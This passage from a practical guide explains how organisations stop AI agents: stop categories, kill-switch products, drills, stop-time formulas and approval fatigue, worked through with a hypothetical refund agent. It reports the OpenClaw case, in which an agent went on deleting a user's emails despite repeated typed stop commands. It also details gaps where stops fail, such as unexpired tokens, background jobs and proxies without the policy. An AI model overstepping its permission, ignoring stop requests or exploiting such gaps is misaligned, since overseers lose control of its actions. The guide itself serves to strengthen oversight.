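The real entry would again have names and phone numbers, and the platform vendor would have a copy of the list. The head of customer service is the last deputy because she is responsible for the refunds and her staff will have to pay them by hand. She needs the same pause-only login as the other deputies before the engineer goes on holiday, because she can't pause the agent without it.

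Public holidays need separate planning because managers often schedule them like ordinary days until somebody notices that nobody has volunteered. The retailer's busiest time for returns starts just after Christmas, when fewer staff are at work and the agent pays more refunds. The retailer should put a name on the rota for Christmas Day, Boxing Day and New Year's Day before the end of the first week of December. If a shift is still empty the evening before, the retailer should pause the agent for that shift and let the refunds wait.

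## Making sure the stop works

The employee on call now has the authority to stop the refund agent and a login that pauses it. Neither helps if payments continue after the pause, and a company that has never tested the pause may not discover this until an incident.

Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was running an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini, and asked it to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, which lost her instruction. As the agent deleted emails, she typed "Do not do that" at 6:01pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept going until she ran to the computer and ended its processes there. Willison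 (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* for Fortune, and other established outlets reported the case, but they all relied on Yue's own account. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. How much she lost is also unclear. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while a speaker Ahmed quotes said the agent deleted the entire inbox.

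OpenClaw did have a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked, and notes that she never sent it on its own. A version released within days added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* is now much longer, but each phrase must still be sent as a message by itself. By default, any other message sent during a task goes to the model as further guidance.

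A longer list of stop phrases helps, but nobody should have to remember one in an emergency. According to *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a guide from the industrial motor maker Kollmorgen, one person must be able to trigger a machine's emergency stop and understand instantly how to do it, without instructions. An agent's stop should meet the same standard, and it should work through software that doesn't depend on the model to interpret or follow the command. The stop also has to be within reach, such as on a phone. In June, OpenClaw gained phone apps for controlling agents remotely, but early reviews were poor, as Hale reports in *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (2026).

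### How much to stop

A stop can cover one request, one session (a single conversation or task), one agent, or every agent on an account. If the refund agent has misread one customer's email, cancelling that session is enough. If it is paying people who have returned nothing, nobody can tell which session will go wrong next, so the employee on call should stop the whole agent. Stopping every agent on the account makes sense when the fault is in something they share, such as the platform, but it also interrupts work that is going fine.

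Stopping every agent may require different people from stopping one. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an Agent ID Administrator can disable one agent, but blocking every agent in the company requires an access policy, a Conditional Access Administrator and an extra licence. Microsoft advises first running the policy in a mode that only reports what it would block, which a company has to do before an incident. The policy also applies only to agents with Microsoft's newer agent identities, so some agents built in older versions of Copilot Studio would keep running.

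### Five ways to stop an agent

| Means | Who can usually do it | How long it takes | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or cancel it in the platform | A user or operator | Seconds, or until the current work ends | Work it has already accepted; scheduled triggers |
| Block its calls to tools or its model | Whoever manages the gateway | Until the next call | Calls already sent; anything that bypasses the gateway |
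| Disable its account or revoke its credentials | An identity administrator, or whoever manages the system it logs in to | Seconds to 90 minutes | The agent itself, with any other credentials it holds |
| End the process | Whoever controls the computer | Seconds, once they reach it | Copies elsewhere; jobs it has handed to other systems |
| Ask the vendor | People on the vendor's list | Unknown until somebody tests it | Anything outside the vendor's systems |

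The first method for stopping an agent is usually the easiest. In ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests, staff who aren't administrators can cancel an agent's workflow from a side panel, according to a post on ServiceNow Community. If the workflow is stuck, an administrator has to end the underlying transaction. If the register listed only the side panel, the employee on call wouldn't know what to try next.

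Blocking calls works well because the agent can do little without its tools. PolicyLayer, which sells such a gateway, says a block applies to the agent's next call but can't recall one the gateway has already forwarded. An engineer can get a similar effect with a flag, a setting stored outside the agent that its software checks before every action. Hemingway (2026) built one in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*. He recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that the agent stops when it can't read the flag, but in his example code the agent keeps running if the flag is missing.

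Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. Many systems give an agent a temporary token when it logs in, and disabling its account only prevents it from getting another. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) gives the normal life of a Microsoft token as 60 or 90 minutes. If the refund agent used such a token to issue refunds, it could send out $43,200 in the 90 minutes after an administrator disabled its account. A company-wide access policy can have the same delay, because Microsoft typically re-checks such policies when a token expires or a critical event occurs.

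Microsoft's faster method can end a token within minutes of someone disabling the account. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) explains that, for software with its own account, this method covers only supported applications' access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's Microsoft data. Other applications may keep their own record of who is logged in. The dependable alternative is to block the agent in the system where it does harm, which for the refund agent means having the payment system refuse its key.

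Sub-agents and background jobs need separate checks. OpenClaw's instructions for stopping a task include an additional command for background processes the agent has started. If the refund agent has already sent AG-0092 a request to change a customer's bank details, stopping the refund agent won't withdraw it. Staff should check the agent's recent calls for anything still in progress, then cancel it in the system running it.

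### Products called "kill switch"

An entry that reads "kill switch: yes" could mean quite different things. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that stops an agent when a trigger keeps starting it on the same records, which prevents needless charges. It wouldn't catch false refunds to 250 different customers. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, uses the name for a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues the agent's tokens. The administrator must also revoke existing tokens, which otherwise stay valid until they expire. Okta plans automatic triggers but has not released them.

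MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce that connects business software, promises stops at all four levels, from one request to a whole account, which staff could trigger from chat tools such as Slack. Operators could let current work finish or cut the agent off at once, and the product would revoke the agent's tokens instantly.

MuleSoft's set-up instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, explain how to quarantine one agent, which blocks it from model proxies, the checkpoints between agents and the models they use. A person has to review the warning and confirm the quarantine. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and only at proxies where someone has applied the kill switch policy. This is narrower than MuleSoft's general release announcement, which described blocking an agent at every proxy at the same time, so a customer should check that every proxy has the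 policy.

Cutting an agent off from its model is a sensible way to stop it, since the agent can't choose another step without the model. But this doesn't undo a payment request the agent has already sent, and it doesn't help the retailer if the refund agent's vendor connects to the model company directly.

### Reaching a safe state

An agent is in a safe state when it can stay as it is throughout the investigation without causing more harm. For the refund agent, this means no payments go out, each refund is either complete or not yet started, and staff know which customers are waiting.

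The machinery safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. They translate fairly well to agents if the agent's credentials take the place of electrical power:

| Category | For a machine | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Block the payment key, whatever the agent is doing |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power | Let the agent finish its current refund, then block the key |
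| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its key working |

The sensor maker wenglor says in *Stop Category* that category 2 stops are not for use when there is danger. Kollmorgen likewise limits emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, depending on an evaluation of the machine's risks. The pause button on an agent platform is often a category 2 stop. Pausing is fine for maintenance, but during a fault somebody should also take away the agent's means of doing harm.

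Cutting the power can be dangerous too. A crane that loses power might drop its load, so the European Union requires lifting machinery to be built so that loads don't fall unexpectedly when the power fails. Similarly, suddenly stopping an agent that moves customer records between systems can leave a record half-moved. The agent needs a category 1 stop that finishes the current record, or a way to reverse the half-finished step.

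For the refund agent, an immediate stop is better because another false payment is worse than an interrupted one. The main danger comes when the agent restarts. If it was stopped after paying a customer but before sending the email that closes the case, it may find the case open and pay again. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a reference based on the order and the returned item, and having the payment system reject any reference it has already paid.

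### When a partial stop is enough

Some work is hard to interrupt. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on accounts used by software, argues that shutting down an agent in a hospital or bank can cause a second incident by breaking a process that people depend on. It recommends reducing the agent's access in steps, for example to read-only or to a few tools. Its analysis draws on a blog post by Cerbos, which sells software for controlling access. The analysis goes too far in calling the kill switch "structurally wrong" for agents in business operations, because refunds and a lot of other office work can wait for an hour.

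A partial stop is suitable when staff know which action is causing the harm and can block it without affecting the agent's other actions. The retailer could take away the refund agent's ability to pay but let it keep reading orders and answering customers. Before relying on this, the retailer should test what the agent tells customers when its payment requests fail, because it might still say that their money is on its way.

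Slowing the agent down is weaker than stopping it. At one refund a minute instead of 12, false refunds of $40 would take 250 minutes to reach $10,000, which gives staff about four hours to investigate. The retailer would still be losing money meanwhile, so a lower rate is useful when staff suspect a fault but haven't confirmed one, and when stopping the agent would do real damage.

The retailer could also require a person to approve each payment, which would temporarily turn the agent into a copilot. One employee couldn't properly check 12 refunds a minute, so a queue would form. The queue is acceptable for an evening if the employee doesn't start approving refunds unread to clear it.

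If nobody knows the cause, stopping the agent completely is safer than removing one permission, because the fault that produced the false refunds could also be affecting its emails or its requests to AG-0092. Staff can restore permissions one at a time once they understand what happened.

### Running a stop drill

A stop drill tests the people and the controls together, and ISACA's poll suggests that few companies hold one regularly. MuleSoft suggests stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use, so that people have practised before they have to stop one for real. This is a good place to start, but such an agent has no real customers or queue of work. TechTarget sees a strong case for drills on live agents as well, to measure response times and check that the agent's credentials no longer work.

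The retailer holds its first live drill at 7pm on Friday 4 December. The head of customer service and the platform vendor know about it, but the employee on call doesn't know the time. A colleague rings to report a refund to someone who returned nothing, and an observer starts a clock:

| Event | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Colleague rings the employee on call | 0:00 |
| Employee answers | 0:45 |
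| Employee has opened the register entry and logged in | 3:00 |
| Employee finishes checking five refunds and decides to stop the agent | 7:00 |
| Employee presses pause | 7:30 |
| Last refund goes out | 9:30 |

For the drill, the observer supplies results for the five-refund check that show two returns missing. The drill is passed if the agent's last refund comes within ten minutes of the phone call. At its normal rate, the agent would take just under 21 minutes to pay out $10,000 in false refunds, so a ten-minute stop leaves nearly 11 minutes for somebody to notice the fault. The drill doesn't measure how long noticing would take, and the ten-minute limit is adequate only if the agent is paying refunds at its normal rate.

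The employee passes, but the last two minutes reveal a problem. The platform's pause stops the agent from accepting new cases but lets it finish those it has already accepted. The agent had accepted 24, which in a real fault could have cost another $960. The retailer therefore gives everyone on the rota a control that blocks the agent's payment key but can't issue a new one, and the head of customer service adds this control to their written authority. In a second drill that evening, payments stop as soon as the employee uses it.

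Checking refunds took longest, at four minutes, because the employee had to search for each one in two systems. A time limit on the decision would help if the records were slow or confusing. OpenAI staff must pause the activity of one of the company's agents unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The refund agent could pay out $14,400 in 30 minutes, so the retailer sets its limit at five minutes.

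Later drills should test different problems. In one, the employee on call doesn't answer, so the colleague has to ring the deputy after two minutes. In another, the platform's login page is down and the employee has to call the vendor. A drill fails if any refund goes out after the stop, even if everyone was quick, or if the employee needed a phone number that wasn't in the entry.

### Deciding to restart

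Kollmorgen's guide includes a rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The same should apply to the temporary pause that customer service employees can use. If nobody with stop authority has answered after 15 minutes, the agent should stay paused.

Microsoft added a note to its documentation in September saying that sponsors must ask an owner or administrator to re-enable an agent in its login system, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation. The note supports the stricter of the two conflicting passages in Microsoft's guide, but it can leave a company waiting to restart an agent if the only owner is on holiday.

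Some products make restarting easy. MuleSoft's announcements describe a restore command that returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. This is useful after a false alarm, but after a real fault that state may include whatever caused it. The engineer should find the cause, correct it and test the correction on a copy before restarting the agent. Staff should also compare the payment records with the open cases, so that customers don't get two refunds or none.

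The backlog also makes restarting the agent risky. After an hour's pause, about 720 refunds could be waiting, and the agent might process them at its top speed of 120 a minute. If the correction hasn't worked, it could make 250 false refunds in just over two minutes. The retailer should restart the agent at one refund a minute, have a person check the first 20 against the warehouse's records, and return to the normal rate only if all 20 are correct.

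### The stop details in the register

These details belong next to the stop authority's name, in the order in which someone would need them:

| Detail | Refund agent, AG-0147 |
|---|---|
| First stop | Block the agent's payment key in the payment system; works from the next payment request |
| Second stop | Pause the agent in the platform; it finishes the cases it has already accepted |
| If either control fails | Ring the platform vendor's incident line, with the retailer's customer number |
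| Smaller stop | Customer service can cancel one customer's session |
| What may still be running | Payments already sent; requests that AG-0092 has accepted; emails, until the pause takes full effect |
| Safe state | No payments going out, each refund either complete or not started, and a list of waiting customers |
| Partial stop | Answer customers without paying; not yet tested, so don't use it |
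| Checks after stopping | A test payment with the blocked key fails; AG-0092 has no open requests from this agent |
| Restart | One refund a minute until a person has checked the first 20 |
| Last drill | 4 December: 9 minutes 30 seconds with pause alone; payments ended at once with the key block |
| Vendor's stop time | Unknown; test call booked for 9 December |
| Next drill | January, or sooner if the platform, the payment key or the rota changes |

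The employee on call should be able to use the first two rows without reading the others. The platform may be down when they need the entry, so the retailer also keeps a copy elsewhere that everyone on the rota can open from a phone.

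## Measuring speed and testing whether a person can stop in time

The only blank field left in the refund agent's entry is decision velocity. The retailer already knows the agent's normal and top speeds, and the drills showed how long a stop takes after a phone call. With a few more measurements, the retailer can work out whether a person can stop the agent in time.

### Five numbers for the register

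The speed entry should be a number, because "high" wouldn't help anyone work out how long they have to stop the agent. The consequential actions to count are those that move money, change or delete data, alter somebody's access or send information outside the company. Each kind needs its own count. The refund agent sends an email with every refund, so a combined count would be 24 actions a minute, and multiplying that by $40 would double the apparent loss.

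The number of actions per minute should come from the system where the actions take effect. For the refund agent, that is the payment system, whose log lists every refund that went out. The agent platform's log may also include requests that the payment system refused. The entry should also state the period the number covers, because the ordinary-week average of 12 a minute will be too low for the week after Christmas.

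An average can hide short bursts. An agent that pays 120 refunds a minute for six minutes and none for the rest of the hour also averages 12 a minute, but it pays out $28,800 in those six minutes. The agent may be able to act faster than the highest rate in its logs, so staff should look for a limit that some system enforces. If there isn't one, they can give a test copy of the agent a large backlog and measure how fast it works.

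The number of copies running in parallel often explains the burst rate. Each copy of the refund agent pays about six refunds a minute. Two copies usually run at once, but the platform's settings allow up to 20, which gives the maximum of 120 refunds a minute. If the vendor raised that cap to 50, the agent could pay 300 refunds a minute without any change to the agent itself.

The share of actions that nobody can undo comes from the access scope field, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. The share also includes actions whose undo period usually ends before anyone notices the mistake.

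The last number is the longest run without a human check, which is the most time that can pass before a person compares some of the agent's actions with what it should have done. Glancing at a screen to see that the agent is running doesn't count as a check. Review records show when people made these checks, and the rota shows when nobody is assigned to make them. At the retailer, nobody routinely compares refunds with returned goods between 6pm on Friday and 9am on Monday. In those 63 hours, the agent pays about 45,000 refunds at its normal rate.

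| Measure | Refund agent, AG-0147 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions per minute | 12 refunds, in an ordinary week | Payment system's log |
| Highest burst rate | 120 refunds a minute | Platform's cap on copies, checked with a test backlog |
| Share that nobody can undo | 100% of refunds | Access scope field and payment log |
| Parallel copies | Usually 2, at most 20 | Platform's run history and settings |
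| Longest run without a human check | 63 hours, every weekend | Review records and rota |

*Safe Operating Speed*, from the newsletter tightmargins, also recommends monitoring an agent's error rate, how often it passes cases to people, and any drift from its usual pattern. Those figures change daily, so they fit better on a monitoring screen that the register links to.

### The six parts of stop time

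The retailer divides stop time, which starts at the first harmful action, into six parts, with separate figures for evenings and nights, in minutes and seconds:

| Part | What happens | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices a false refund | 6:00 | 16:00 |
| Notification | That person finds the register entry and rings the employee on call | 1:30 | 2:00 |
| Acknowledgement | The employee on call, or a deputy, answers | 0:45 | 4:00 |
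| Decision | The employee logs in, checks five refunds and decides | 6:15 | 8:00 |
| Execution | The employee blocks the payment key | 0:30 | 1:00 |
| Delay before the stop takes effect | Refunds continue after the block | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Stop time | | 15:00 | 31:00 |

The evening figures from acknowledgement onwards come from the drills. The evening figures for detection and notification are estimates. Almost the whole night column is also estimated, because the retailer has never held a drill at night. For the night estimates, the retailer assumes that fewer people are reading customers' messages, that the first call may go unanswered, and that a tired employee uses the full five minutes allowed for checking refunds.

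Detection time is the hardest part to measure, since everybody involved in a drill knows when the fault began. The retailer could pay false refunds to accounts it owns and time how long staff take to notice. It should pay several a minute, because a single false refund is harder to spot than the fault the test imitates. tightmargins calls the delay before staff notice "detection latency" and wants teams to write it down before an agent goes live.

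### Comparing it with the time available

The retailer also needs to know how long it can let the fault continue:

time available = acceptable loss / (actions per minute × share faulty × loss per action)

The part in brackets is the loss per minute. If every refund is false, the refund agent loses 12 × 1 × $40, or $480, a minute at its normal rate, and loses $10,000 in about 20.8 minutes. Stop time has to be shorter than that, with a margin for days when something goes wrong.

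| Case, with every refund false | Time available | Stop time | Loss by the time it stops | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, 12 a minute | 20.8 minutes | 15 minutes | $7,200 | Yes |
| Evening, 120 a minute | 2.1 minutes | 15 minutes | $72,000 | No |
| Night, 12 a minute | 20.8 minutes | 31 minutes | $14,880 | No |
| Night, 120 a minute | 2.1 minutes | 31 minutes | $148,800 | No |

At 120 refunds a minute, the loss passes $10,000 almost four minutes before anyone is likely to notice the fault, so answering the phone faster wouldn't help. At the normal rate at night, the loss passes $10,000 while the retailer is still trying to get someone to answer.

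These results depend on the loss per action. The average refund is $40, but the payment system allows up to $200, and a fault that changes who gets a refund may also change how much they get. If every false refund were for $200, the retailer would have just over four minutes to stop the agent at the normal rate, and the evening stop would fail too. Using the average is reasonable for a fault that pays the wrong people ordinary amounts, but the maximum is safer when nobody knows what the fault might be.

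The share of faulty actions affects both the time available to stop the agent and the time needed to detect the fault. If only one refund in five is false, the time available rises to about 104 minutes. But the employee on call stops the agent only if at least two of the last five refunds have no returned goods, which would happen only about 26% of the time. In the other 74% of cases, the employee may conclude that nothing is wrong. Checking 20 refunds would find at least two false ones about 93% of the time. This would take 16 minutes at the speed of the drill, which is acceptable with 104 minutes available but not with 20.8. A single false refund among the first five is therefore a reason to keep checking, and to stop the agent if the time for deciding runs out.

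Some agents can do more damage in one action than the company will accept, as happened with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. For these agents, the time available is zero, so the formula isn't needed.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it couldn't stop its trading software quickly enough. The software involved no AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

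Knight updated seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August a new type of customer order switched it on. The old code had originally stopped trading when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the old code since. As a result, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute.

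Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, so detection wasn't the main problem. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where a given position came from.

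Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then failed the same way as the eighth. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have shortened the decision and avoided that mistake.

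Staff had also missed a chance before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01am, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the order router and described an error. According to the SEC, Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review messages of that kind. TinyFish's *When Damage Outruns Detection*, a vendor's newsletter, nevertheless describes them as automated alerts that went unread. When a company estimates its own stop time, notification is complete only when a warning reaches somebody who knows that it requires action, so a message to a shared inbox that people routinely ignore doesn't count.

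### How nuclear regulators test a human response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to decide whether people can act in time. Its fire rules for older nuclear plants require physical protection between duplicate sets of safety equipment, such as a barrier that resists fire for three hours. Some plants have asked to rely instead on staff who would leave the control room and operate equipment by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 NRC guide, helps the agency's reviewers judge those requests. A company that relies on a person to stop an agent is in a similar position, because the person replaces a built-in limit.

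The guide compares the time an action takes with the time available, which it measures from the cue, the signal that tells operators to act, until the harm occurs. This starts the clock later than the register does. A company can do the same if it first subtracts the money lost before the cue. In the evening, detection takes six minutes, during which the refund agent pays out $2,880. The remaining $7,120 lasts about 14.8 minutes, and the rest of the stop takes nine, which leaves the same 5.8-minute margin as before. If the company starts the clock at the alert but still divides the full $10,000 by the loss per minute, the available time will look six minutes longer than it is.

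The NRC separates diagnosis, in which operators examine the evidence and decide to act, from implementation. Implementation includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked. A drill for stopping an agent should include equivalent steps, such as finding a laptop, logging in and confirming that payments have stopped. People tend to leave these steps out when they estimate the stopping time without running a drill.

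The guide also distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An action is feasible if people have shown they can complete it within the available time, even if they succeed only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. The drills support the claim that an evening stop is feasible at the normal rate, assuming the estimate for detection is right. They don't show that it is reliable, since they tested one employee on one evening.

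Some of the fire actions in the guide need no diagnosis. Once operators know where the fire is, they follow a procedure to protect certain equipment, even if nothing has failed yet. The retailer could similarly have the on-call employee block the payment key at night as soon as anyone reports a false refund, and check the records afterwards. That would save five minutes, but the night stop would still take 26 minutes and cost $12,480.

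The comparison with nuclear plants has limits. Plant operators are on shift and have training and written procedures for fires, while the retailer's employee may be asleep at home. An agent can also speed up tenfold when a sale begins, so the retailer has to repeat the test at each speed the agent may run at.

### Why slow stops matter more than the average

Suppose the retailer holds ten drills at the normal rate. Nine stops take 12 minutes each, and one takes 42 because the person on call has left their phone in another room and the deputy's login has expired. The average is 15 minutes, which passes the test. But in a real fault, a 42-minute stop would cost $20,160, twice what the retailer will accept.

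Response times are often skewed, because a stop can't be much quicker than the time it takes to answer a phone and log in, but it can take far longer. Adding up the average for each of the six parts hides how long the slowest stops take. The parts also tend to be slow at the same time. On New Year's Eve, for example, fewer people are watching, fewer answer and fewer can help. It is better to time whole stops and keep every result.

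Analysts of nuclear accidents have a formula for the chance that a crew responds too late, which Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives as:

chance of being too late = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

T is the time available minus the time needed to carry out the action after people decide on it. T½ is the median response time, so half of all responses are faster. σ (sigma) measures how widely response times vary, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ (phi) is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the result into a probability.

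For the refund agent in the evening, T is 20.8 minutes minus the half minute it takes to block the key, or 20.3. If a typical stop takes 15 minutes, the same subtraction makes T½ 14.5. With a fairly small spread, σ = 0.3, the formula gives a 13% chance of being too late. With a wide spread, σ = 0.6, the chance is 29%, even though the typical stop is just as fast. To be in time 19 times out of 20, the retailer would need a typical stop time of about 13 minutes with the small spread and about 8 with the wide one.

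Those percentages are only illustrative, because analysts developed the method for trained nuclear crews and nobody has shown that it fits office workers with phones. But they show why 5.8 spare minutes is a thin margin, and why speeding up the slowest stops can help more than taking a few seconds off a typical one.

A few successful drills can't establish the spread either. If a company holds ten drills and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same level that fewer than one stop in 20 fails, the company would need 59 successful drills in a row. Few companies will hold that many for one agent, but they can pool results from agents that share a rota and a control. They should also require even the slowest plausible stop to be in time.

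### Where the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the loss per minute stays constant. Suppose fraudsters find an email that makes the refund agent pay anyone who asks, and share it online. If false refunds start at 12 a minute and double every five minutes, the loss passes $10,000 in just under ten minutes instead of 20.8. By the fifteenth minute, it is about $24,000. Knight's losses weren't steady either, because its own trades moved the market. According to the SEC, in 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. When the orders stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of shares it didn't want, so its total loss wasn't yet settled.

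Some harm can't sensibly be priced, such as the refund agent putting one customer's details in another customer's email. The retailer can instead set a limit on the number of people affected and divide that limit by the number of faulty emails a minute. With a limit of 20 people and 12 faulty emails a minute, it has about 1.7 minutes to stop the agent. If the retailer won't accept even one such email, the time available is zero, so it has to prevent the fault rather than rely on someone to stop the agent.

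A slow fault can cost as much as a fast one. If one refund in a hundred is false, the refund agent loses $4.80 a minute, and the retailer has nearly 35 hours to stop it. But a check of five refunds would almost never reveal the fault, and nobody compares refunds with returns at weekends. If the fault began at 6pm on Friday, it would cost $18,144 by 9am on Monday. For faults like this, the longest period without a human check matters far more than how quickly someone answers the phone.

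Such a fault can last for months. The newsletter tightmargins describes a team that found an automated process still adjusting prices five months after the person who built it had changed roles. This is an anecdote, and the newsletter gives no data on how common such cases are. To look for slow faults, a company can have someone check a larger sample of actions at fixed intervals against independent records, such as the warehouse's.

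### What surveys say about agents that act unwatched

Detection takes up more than half of the refund agent's stop time at night, and surveys suggest that few companies have the monitoring to shorten it. In December, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey it conducted with Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. According to EY's own summary, 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair. The 6% figure reflects a demanding standard, because a company with excellent monitoring but weak recovery would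 not meet it. EY also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells advice on controls.

Results like these depend heavily on the wording. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* reports that 95% of organisations don't let agents make fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions without human review. This figure and EY's 41% could both be true, because a decision can be material without being high-stakes, and an agent can make a decision that a person then reviews. In a third survey, reported in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

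A survey of senior AI executives that EY (2026) released in September is sometimes misquoted as showing that 85% of agentic AI systems act before a person reviews what they do. The 85% more plausibly refers to executives who acknowledged that at least some of their agentic systems act without real-time human involvement. *AI Misalignment Incidents OpenAI Disclosed Include* (Blake, 2026) reports the result this way in its main text, but its summary applies the figure to systems. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) puts the sample at 202 decision-makers, and a survey of executives is a poor way to count systems. Neither version mentions review, and both would cover an agent that reorders printer paper once a week. The figure is also easy to confuse with one that EY (2026) published in March, when 85% of technology leaders said they put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting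 of AI.

None of these surveys measured how many actions an agent takes in a minute or how long it takes a person to stop it. A company can get those numbers only from its own logs and drills.

### The highest speed at which a person is in time

The employee on call doesn't have time to work through a formula during an incident. The retailer can rearrange it in advance to find the highest rate at which a human stop still works:

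highest rate = acceptable loss / (stop time × share faulty × loss per action)

If every refund is false and the stop time is 15 minutes, this is $10,000 / (15 × 1 × $40), or about 16 refunds a minute. With a 31-minute stop time, it is about 8. These figures are a rough version, for one agent, of what tightmargins calls "safe operating speed", the pace at which an organisation can still notice and correct its mistakes.

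The retailer adds them to the decision velocity field, with the date and the assumptions behind them:

| Time of day | Highest rate at which a person is in time | Normal rate | Result on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 16 refunds a minute | 12 | In time by 5.8 minutes; reliability not shown |
| Night | 8 refunds a minute | 12 | Too late |

Neither figure includes a margin, so the real limits should be lower. The retailer should repeat the calculation after every drill, and whenever the average refund, the cap on copies or the rota changes. The evening result will probably not hold in the weeks after Christmas, when a rise of just over a third in the number of refunds would take the agent past 16 a minute. The agent already fails the test at night, so the retailer can't leave it running overnight with a person as the only protection.

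## Choosing controls for agents that act too fast

The refund agent fails the test at night even at its normal rate, and at its top speed it fails at any hour. The retailer has seven ways to respond, and they change different parts of the calculation:

| Control | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action beforehand | Share of faulty actions that go through | Reviewers' time, and a wait for every customer |
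| Cap the rate | Actions per minute | A queue whenever demand exceeds the cap |
| Delay irreversible actions | When the loss begins | Correct actions wait too |
| Cap the total | The largest possible loss, whatever the stop time | Correct actions stop too once the agent reaches the cap |
| Stop automatically | Stop time | False alarms, and faults that the trigger misses |
| Narrow access | Loss per action | Staff do the work the agent no longer can |
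| Don't deploy the agent | Actions per minute, which fall to zero | Everything the agent was saving |

The retailer has already narrowed the agent's access, but the agent can still issue false refunds of ordinary size, so the retailer needs another control.

### Approving each refund beforehand

If a reviewer needs 90 seconds for each refund, approving 12 a minute would keep 18 reviewers busy at once (12 × 1.5). Covering all 168 hours of the week would take 76 full-time employees. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $60,000 a week, six times the loss the retailer will accept from one fault.

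The reviewers might not catch much either. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which one prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

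Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering too many prompts, could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five in six testers missed the command early on. Those testers may have shown automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, or some may not have understood the command. Anthropic's results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Refund reviewers would have an easier question to answer, and in a serious fault they would see many false refunds instead of one. But if they caught only 13.6% of false refunds, the loss would pass $10,000 in 24 minutes instead of 21.

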